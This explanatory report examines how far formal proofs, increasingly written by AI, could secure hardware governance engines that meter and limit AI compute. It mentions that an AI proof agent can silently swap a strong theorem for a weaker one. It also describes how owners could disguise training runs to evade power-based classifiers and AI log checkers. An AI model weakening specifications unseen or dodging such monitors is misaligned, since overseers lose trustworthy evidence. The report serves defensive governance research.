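The theorem adds whole numbers of any size, while `evaluate` adds 96-bit numbers that can wrap around. The line marked `h` assumes the total is below 2^96, which excludes exactly the requests an attacker would use. The theorem therefore holds even for the faulty evaluator. Lean's list of axioms would not show this problem, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement.

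A reader could easily misjudge what a published theorem covers. For example, Klaus and colleagues describe one of Aleph's theorems as showing that the function's result never exceeds a certain limit, but the Lean statement covers only calls in which the optional third limit is absent. The code shows that the claim is also true when the third limit is present, but the theorem doesn't prove that case.

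Specifications that an AI writes need particular care. Fang and Xiong's agent wrote both the interpreter and the theorems about it, and no person reviewed either. For an instruction that jumps to a calculated address, one theorem requires the new address to equal the result of helper functions that the interpreter also uses to calculate it. If the agent had misunderstood the manual when writing one of these functions, the interpreter and its specification could contain the same mistake and the proof would still succeed. A separate theorem, that the address is always even, would catch only some errors. For a governance engine, people or a different AI system could write the specification from the manual without seeing the code.

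Engineers also need to check that the proof covers the program they will run. When Klaus and colleagues' tools couldn't translate a function, the team sometimes rewrote it in simpler Rust and verified the new version. They consider the two versions equivalent but did not prove this in Lean.

### How far could the cost fall?

The seL4 team spent nearly 14 person-years on the kernel, its specifications and its proof, including 11 on the proof. If AI had done all the proof work at negligible cost, the total would have fallen by about 80%. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2017 that verified software cost five times as much as good ordinary engineering, and a reduction of that size would roughly close the gap. Updates could also become cheaper, since many proof repairs repeat the old argument with small changes.

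How close AI comes to this saving depends largely on how well it can find and prove invariants. The seL4 team spent eight person-years linking the two specifications. Establishing invariants took 80% of that time, or more than half of the whole proof effort. Some of this work was proving invariants the team had already found, which AI can increasingly do. Klaus and colleagues' AI provers could not yet find invariants, but the researchers expect this to change as the provers improve.

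Specifications seem to take little work by comparison, since seL4's abstract specification took only about four person-months to write. But linking the two specifications later led to about 500 changes to them, roughly half of which concerned bugs in the kernel's algorithms or design. People found these errors because a proof failed. When its proofs fail repeatedly, Fang and Xiong's agent re-examines the theorem, the code and the data types, and rewrites whatever it judges to be wrong. This is efficient, but a person may never learn that the original requirement was mistaken, or that the agent replaced a strong theorem with a weaker one. Anyone who reviews a changed specification should therefore also see the failed proof that prompted the change.

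Cheaper proofs also lead to more review. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a team that verifies ten times as much code has ten times as much specification to read. For seL4, Klein and colleagues proved short properties, such as integrity, about the long specification, so that readers could gain confidence in it without relying only on reading every line. AI would make each additional property cheaper to prove. Governments that shared a governance engine could each list the properties they wanted, for example that one permission never releases two workloads, and have their own AI systems try to prove them all. If a proof failed, the property might be false or merely difficult to prove, and experts would have to find out which. Experts would also have to think of the right properties, which they can fail to do, as they did with WPA2.

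## How much of an on-chip governance engine could be proven?

Experts can look for the right properties to prove about a governance engine one part at a time. For each part, the table lists the theorem the parties would want, the nearest precedent, and the assumptions the theorem would still require.

The verdicts in the last column are judgements based on the precedents, and no source gives them. "Done at this size" means someone has produced a machine-checked proof of a similar property for a component of comparable size. "Plausible" means suitable methods exist but no such proof is publicly known. "No formal statement" means nobody knows how to write the whole property as mathematics.

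| Part | Theorem one would want | Nearest precedent | Remaining assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | The processor starts only firmware that the right parties signed | NVIDIA's boot firmware, free of run-time errors | No voltage glitches, correct keys in the chip | Plausible |
| Update approval | The device installs only newer updates that k independent parties signed | Parfait's certificate-signing module | Unforgeable signatures, independent key holders | Plausible |
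| Parser | Every accepted file gets the meaning that the written format gives it | CompCert's parser, Jitk's decoder | A format that all parties read in the same way | Done at this size |
| Evaluator | Every decision is the one that the policy language prescribes | AWS's authorization engine | Correct compiler, true inputs | Done at this size |
| Rule content | No allowed request violates the agreed property | SymCert's analyses for Cedar | The right property, a correct solver | Done at this size, for single decisions |
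| Usage counters | The count equals the operations that the accelerator performed | Circuit proofs such as CHERIoT-Ibex's | An accurate description of the accelerator | Plausible |
| Isolation kernel | Other firmware can't change the count or read the key | seL4 | One core, no stray memory access, no timing leaks | Done at this size |
| Links between chips | Only approved engines can read or alter messages | Proofs about WPA2 and WireGuard | No compromised engine | Plausible |
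| Workload classification | The engine recognises every training run | None | – | No formal statement |
| Processor RTL | The core executes every instruction as defined | CHERIoT-Ibex | Memory that answers in time, an accurate definition | Done at this size |
| Clock | Time never runs backwards, and no licence outlives its expiry | Circuit proofs in general | An oscillator that runs at the right speed | Plausible |
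| Tamper sensors | Every intrusion erases the keys in time | None | – | No formal statement |
| Fabrication | The finished chip behaves like its RTL | Automatic checks from RTL to logic gates | – | No formal statement |

Proven components can't always be combined. seL4's RISC-V proofs are for 64-bit processors with address translation, but Ibex is a 32-bit core without it, so the proven kernel can't run on that proven core. *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) describes end-to-end proofs for CVA6-CHERI. Its base design, CVA6, is available as a 64-bit core with address translation, so a compatible proven kernel and core may eventually exist. Designers could also skip the kernel and run one small verified program directly on Ibex, as Parfait does.

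Part of the tamper response is a circuit, so engineers could prove, for example, that it erases the keys within a fixed number of clock cycles after a sensor raises an alarm. But they have no mathematical description of every drill, laser and probe that should trigger a sensor, so the evidence that the sensors work comes from certification and attempted attacks. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale in 2025 had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such hardware, and researchers had broken an older IBM device of the same type.

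For the links, Petrie and Aarne propose that each engine choose a random key for the data it sends and share it with approved receivers. Anyone who compromises one engine could then read or forge messages from every engine whose key the compromised one holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest AES-GCM, a common encryption method that numbers its messages and can reveal a secret key if a number repeats. The specification would therefore have to forbid repeats, the property that the proofs about WPA2 left out. *NoC-Out* (2026) presents a library for generating formally verified networks, but these connect components inside a single chip, with no attacker on the wires between them.

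### Approval by k signers

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the update check. It receives a firmware file, a list of signatures, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the required number of signers, k. In simplified form:

```
approved = empty set
for each (name, signature):
    skip it if name is not authorised or is already in approved
    if signature is valid for this firmware under name's key:
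        add name to approved
return whether approved contains at least k names
```

The invariant is that every name in `approved` belongs to an authorised signer and came with a valid signature on this firmware. It holds for the empty set, and the only line that adds a name preserves it. A set can't contain the same name twice, so whenever the function returns "true", at least k different authorised names have valid signatures. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same hash (a short fingerprint of the file, which is what the parties sign). Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this but have not proved it.

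The parties want approval from k independent parties, which is a stronger condition. Suppose k is 2 and the table of signers looks like this:

| Name | Public key |
|---|---|
| Ministry | K1 |
| Regulator | K1 |
| Partner state | K2 |

Whoever holds the private key for K1 can sign once and submit the same signature under the names "Ministry" and "Regulator". The function returns "true", and the theorem still holds because the names are different.

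Programmers have made this kind of mistake in real update systems. The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for secure software updates that can require signatures from several keys. GitLab's *Go-tuf Improperly handles multiple key IDs for the same public keys* (2022) describes a flaw in a Go version of TUF that let one key have several identifiers. According to the Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2022), an attacker who could insert keys could make devices accept a change without enough valid signatures. GitLab rated the severity low because the attack required a faulty list of keys.

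RustSec lists a simpler error in tough, a TUF library from AWS, which counted several signatures from one key as if they came from different keys. TUF's reference implementation, written in Python, had the same problem, and GitLab's *Python-TUF vulnerable to incorrect threshold signature computation for new root metadata* (2022) reports a similar error in another part of it that year. A proof that required k different keys would have exposed all of these errors, including the one in the Go version, which a proof that required only k different names could have missed.

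A better specification for the update check is:

```
install(update) only if
    at least k different keys on the current list signed the whole file
    and  update.version > stored_version
    and  the new list of signers contains no key twice
    and  1 <= new_k <= number of keys on the new list
```

The last two conditions are necessary because Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the list of signers and the value of k. If an update set k to 0, anyone could install any update, and the theorem about k names would still be true. If it set k higher than the number of keys, nobody could ever install another update.

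Engineers could prove that a program meets all four conditions. The remaining gap is that a proof about keys doesn't establish who controls them, since one government could secretly control two keys or steal a second one. The device can't detect this, so the parties need other evidence about who holds each key.

The condition on versions prevents a different attack, in which an owner reloads an older version of the file. Suppose every party signed version 7 in January, and version 8 closed a loophole in March. Version 7 still has enough valid signatures, so the original pseudocode accepts it. The new condition blocks this, provided that the version number is part of the signed file and the owner can't lower the stored number.

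This still doesn't guarantee that every chip uses the latest version. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the parties, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version when the parties can't all agree on a new one. After everyone had signed version 8, a majority could secretly extend version 7 and use it in some of their data centres. Those chips would have a valid extension and no way to detect that version 8 existed.

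A theorem about a single chip can't rule this out, because the two versions run on different chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting extensions, but they leave the details to further research. Engineers could try to prove separately that these devices never sign conflicting extensions.

### Counting each operation once

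When engines pass their running totals to one another, they can count the same operation twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

If each chip keeps a single total and adds whatever total arrives, chip A adds the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000. The true number is 3,000, because B's total already included A's operations. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each engine keep a log with a separate entry for every source. When data arrives, the engine compares the sender's log with its own and keeps the higher number for each source:

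| Event | Single total on A | Single total on B | Log on A | Log on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | 0 | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends data to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | 2,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends data to A | 5,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Keeping the higher of two single totals would also give 3,000 here, but it can miss operations. If A sent its data to both B and C, and each performed 1,000 operations before replying, the highest total would be 3,000, but the true number would be 4,000. The logs would give 4,000, because B and C have separate entries.

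The invariant for any chip c and any other source s is:

```
log_c[s]  =  the highest count that s had reached when it sent data
             that could have influenced the data now on c
```

For c's own entry, the log contains c's current count. The proof is by induction over the events:

- At the start, each engine turns its accelerator off and on again to clear the memory, so no other source can have influenced its data. Its own count is zero.
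- When the accelerator performs an operation, only its own entry changes.
- Sending data doesn't change the sender's log.
- When data arrives, anything that influenced the sender's data can now influence the receiver's. The highest count for each source is therefore the higher of the two entries.

Adding up the entries then counts each contributing operation once. Computer scientists call this idea a "vector clock" and use it to work out which events in a network could have affected one another.

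The proof treats sending data as a single event, but a real transfer takes time, so the accelerator could keep computing after the log has left. The results could then influence the last part of the data. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for these operations to the log in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeded the allowance. They would also hold back incoming data until the transfer finished. A formal model would need to include these steps, because a proof that assumes instantaneous messages would not cover computation during the transfer.

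The invariant also requires every source to have its own identifier. If two chips shared an identifier and each performed 1,000 operations, the log would show 1,000 instead of 2,000. Some work also doesn't appear in the final log. If a chip generates ten answers and sends only the best to the rest of the cluster, the other nine may have used computing power without influencing the result. The parties would have to decide whether their limit applies to all operations performed or only those that contributed to the result.

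Above all, the local counts have to be accurate. If chip A's counter recorded only half of its operations, its entry would be 1,000, both engines would agree on a total of 2,000, and the proof about the log would still be valid.

### What would make a local count true?

To prove that a counter is accurate, engineers need a formal description of what the accelerator does. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) identifies only one framework, 3LA, that provides open-source formal descriptions of such hardware. Its case studies include an accelerator for speech recognition and another for convolutions, an operation common in image processing. A data-centre GPU is far more complicated, and its design is secret. The manufacturer could attempt the proof internally, but rival governments would then have to trust the manufacturer or get access to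 the design.

An engine could instead check the developer's account of the workload by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 main computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about one result in 192. If an owner falsified 1,000 results of equal size, the chance that the engine checked none of them would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. Engineers could prove such a bound if the owner can't predict which results the engine will check or tamper with what it reads. But this only tests operations that the developer declared, and an accelerator could also perform undeclared ones.

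Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. They let a developer convince others that a computation ran as declared without revealing the model or the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, find that producing these proofs still takes a lot of computing resources. In their measurements, one configuration for fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

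Power measurements could reveal undeclared work, since every operation uses energy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current in five-second windows. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. An inspector can use their own probe instead of relying on the chip's built-in power readings, which the owner's software can forge or replay.

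Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways to make training look like inference. They retrained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training runs for every disguise except one, which updates only a small part of the model and surrounds each update with ordinary inference. For that disguise, the rate was between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule for detecting the brief drop in power during an update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, but a government might still accept that slowdown.

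These results are encouraging, but they come from one GPU and four disguises. The team also designed the additional rule with the hardest disguise in mind, and a new disguise might hide the drop in power. A proof could show that the classifier's code performs the published calculation, but not that the classifier recognises every training run, because nobody has a mathematical definition of training that covers every possible disguise.

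### Rules that depend on past usage

Zelkova and Cedar's analyser examine one request at a time, but a compute limit depends on everything the chip has already done. An analyser can handle this by treating the running count as an unknown. For the corrected ten-line evaluator, a solver can prove that no allowed workload takes the count to the limit, whatever the count was before.

To cover a chip's whole history, an engineer adds a description of how the engine updates the count. The solver then searches for a solution to either of these formulas, where the limit is positive and stays the same:

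```
start:  count = 0  AND  count >= limit

step:   count < limit  AND  the policy allows the workload
        AND  count + ops >= limit
```

If neither query has a solution, induction shows that the count stays below the limit after any number of workloads. The solver runs only these two queries, however long the chip has been in use.

The argument assumes that the engine handles one request at a time. Suppose the limit is 10 units, the count is 6, and two workloads of 3 units each arrive together. If the engine evaluates both before it updates the count, it compares 9 with the limit each time and allows both, and the count reaches 12. Analysing the policy can't reveal this mistake. Engineers would have to prove that the engine adds each allowed workload to the count before it evaluates the next request.

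Other mistakes are in the policy but become visible only over several requests. Suppose the parties want to limit a chip to 100 units in any 30 days, but the drafter writes a rule that allows 100 units per calendar month. A chip could use 90 units on 31 January and another 90 on 1 February. Each decision follows the rule, but the chip has used 180 units in two days. A solver can find this loophole if the formula describes two requests in a row, with the monthly reset between them.

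Finding no violation in two requests, or in ten, doesn't prove that a longer sequence is safe. Proving that requires finding an invariant, which here would have to include the chip's usage on each of the last 30 days. Policy language designers could make this easier by limiting policies to a few kinds of stored information, such as a running total and a fixed number of daily totals. They could then prove the necessary invariants once for each kind.

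*Resourced Authority* contains a rule that depends on its own previous decision. The rule authorises an AI agent for one period at a time, based on how far public support exceeds opposition. Restarting a stopped agent requires a larger margin than keeping a running one going. If restarting requires a margin of 70 and continuing requires 50, then at a margin of 60 a running agent continues and a stopped one stays stopped.

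A solver that examines a single period has no information about the previous one, so it finds that both outcomes are possible. It can still prove that the agent never receives more computing power in one period than a fixed ceiling, because the rule always applies that ceiling last. But the ceiling doesn't limit the total over many periods. The rule also requires the agent to be within a certified safety range, but the model takes this as a yes-or-no input from outside, so analysing the rule can't show that the certification was right.

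### Does the defender "just win"?

Dalrymple argues that in software "the defender just wins" when attackers and defenders are both as capable as possible. His evidence is HACMS, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. He excludes physical and electromagnetic attacks from this claim and acknowledges that much work remains, such as verifying NVIDIA's drivers for use with seL4. But he expects AI to greatly reduce the effort the proofs require.

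The claim is credible for code that stays the same, such as a small interpreter with a complete specification. It is harder to defend for the engine in the flexHEG proposals, which has rules that may change every ten minutes, general-purpose logic, and checks made by AI systems.

Automatic analysis could keep up with a new rule every ten minutes, or up to 144 updates a day, as long as the policy language stayed the same. Changing the evaluator would require new proof work, which took about a person-year for one small feature of seL4. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) acknowledges that people who verify software by hand must redo much of the work when requirements change, but claims that AI removes this obstacle and makes verification "essential to productivity". Even if the paper is right about its own approach, people would still need time to read each new specification.

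Approving the rules would probably be harder than proving anything about them. Government officials couldn't study and sign a new rule every ten minutes, so computers would have to sign automatically, using keys that are always available to them. The Update Framework recommends that stealing such keys should not put devices at immediate risk. A governance engine could follow this advice by letting automatic signers tighten the rules, for example by lowering a limit, but not loosen them. Engineers could prove that the device enforces this restriction.

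A thief with enough of those keys could then no longer loosen the rules, but could still lower a rival's limits to zero. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline ruleset that would always allow small computations, which would reduce the damage. They also consider the opposite restriction, under which rules can only become more permissive. That would protect owners from abusive updates but make emergency limits impossible.

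Allowing policies to be arbitrary programs limits what anyone can prove about them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No analyser could therefore always determine whether a policy would ever accept an expired licence. Proofs about the interpreter that runs the policies would still hold.

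Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem in relation to the workloads developers submit, but are unsure how much it matters in practice. An engine can avoid the problem by recording each operation as it happens instead of predicting what a program will do, but it may then discover a violation only after part of the forbidden work is done. The parties could write policies in a restricted language such as Cedar, which keeps questions about them decidable.

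Checks by AI systems are the hardest to reconcile with Dalrymple's claim. He suggests that the engine could keep a large model's weights encrypted during training and release them only after the model passes a set of evaluations. These could include attacks by another AI system that searches for weaknesses. Engineers could prove that the weights stay encrypted until a valid "pass" arrives, but nobody has a formula for "this model is safe to release". If the attacking system overlooked a weakness, it would report a pass, and the engine would release a dangerous model even though the proof still held.

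Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest that a language model running locally could read the engine's logs and look for disguised workloads. They warn that an owner who doesn't fear detection could keep changing a forbidden workload until an automatic check accepts it. An owner with a copy of the checking model could do this in private. This attack doesn't exploit any software bug, so Dalrymple's claim can apply to the code that carries out a decision but not to the judgement behind it.

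### Effort and safeguards other than proof

Petrie and Aarne's 10 to 40 person-years for the guarantee processor cover only the design of an open-source block that manufacturers could build into their chips. They also estimate the other parts of the project:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing processors | 2–4 |
| Guarantee processor block | 10–40 |
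| Language for describing workloads, with a checking system | About 20 |
| Tools to translate accelerator programs into that language | About 4 |
| Basic rule checks | 4 |
| More sophisticated rule checks | 10 or more |

The total is roughly 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts or writing machine-checked proofs. seL4's main proof took 11 person-years, but a governance engine could reuse an existing kernel, compiler and processor core. It would need new proofs mainly for the update check, the parser, the evaluator and the operation log, all of which could be much smaller than seL4. A few person-years seems a reasonable guess for these proofs, so they would probably increase the total only modestly. Adapting a proven kernel or core to a new chip could add considerably more.

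Petrie and Aarne propose other safeguards for threats that proofs can't address. One is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device, run the same instructions on all of them, and let them vote when their results differ. If one factory had secretly altered its processor, the other two could outvote it. Petrie and Aarne caution that extra processors may also give a saboteur more opportunities to block the chip.

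Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, each of which supplies one processor. The device locks down if the processors disagree, which prevents either bloc from secretly loosening the rules but also lets either one disable the chip. Both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the results and the enclosure around it, though the circuit could be small enough to verify.

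Voting doesn't protect against a mistake in firmware that all the processors share. Three processors running the faulty ten-line evaluator would compute the same wrapped-around sum and vote to allow the workload. A proof would expose that mistake, but it couldn't reveal that one factory had altered its chips, so the parties would need both the proof and voting.

The parties could also run the engine on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect. Engineers can load different configurations that perform the same function, so a factory that wanted to sabotage the engine would not know in advance which part of the chip to alter.
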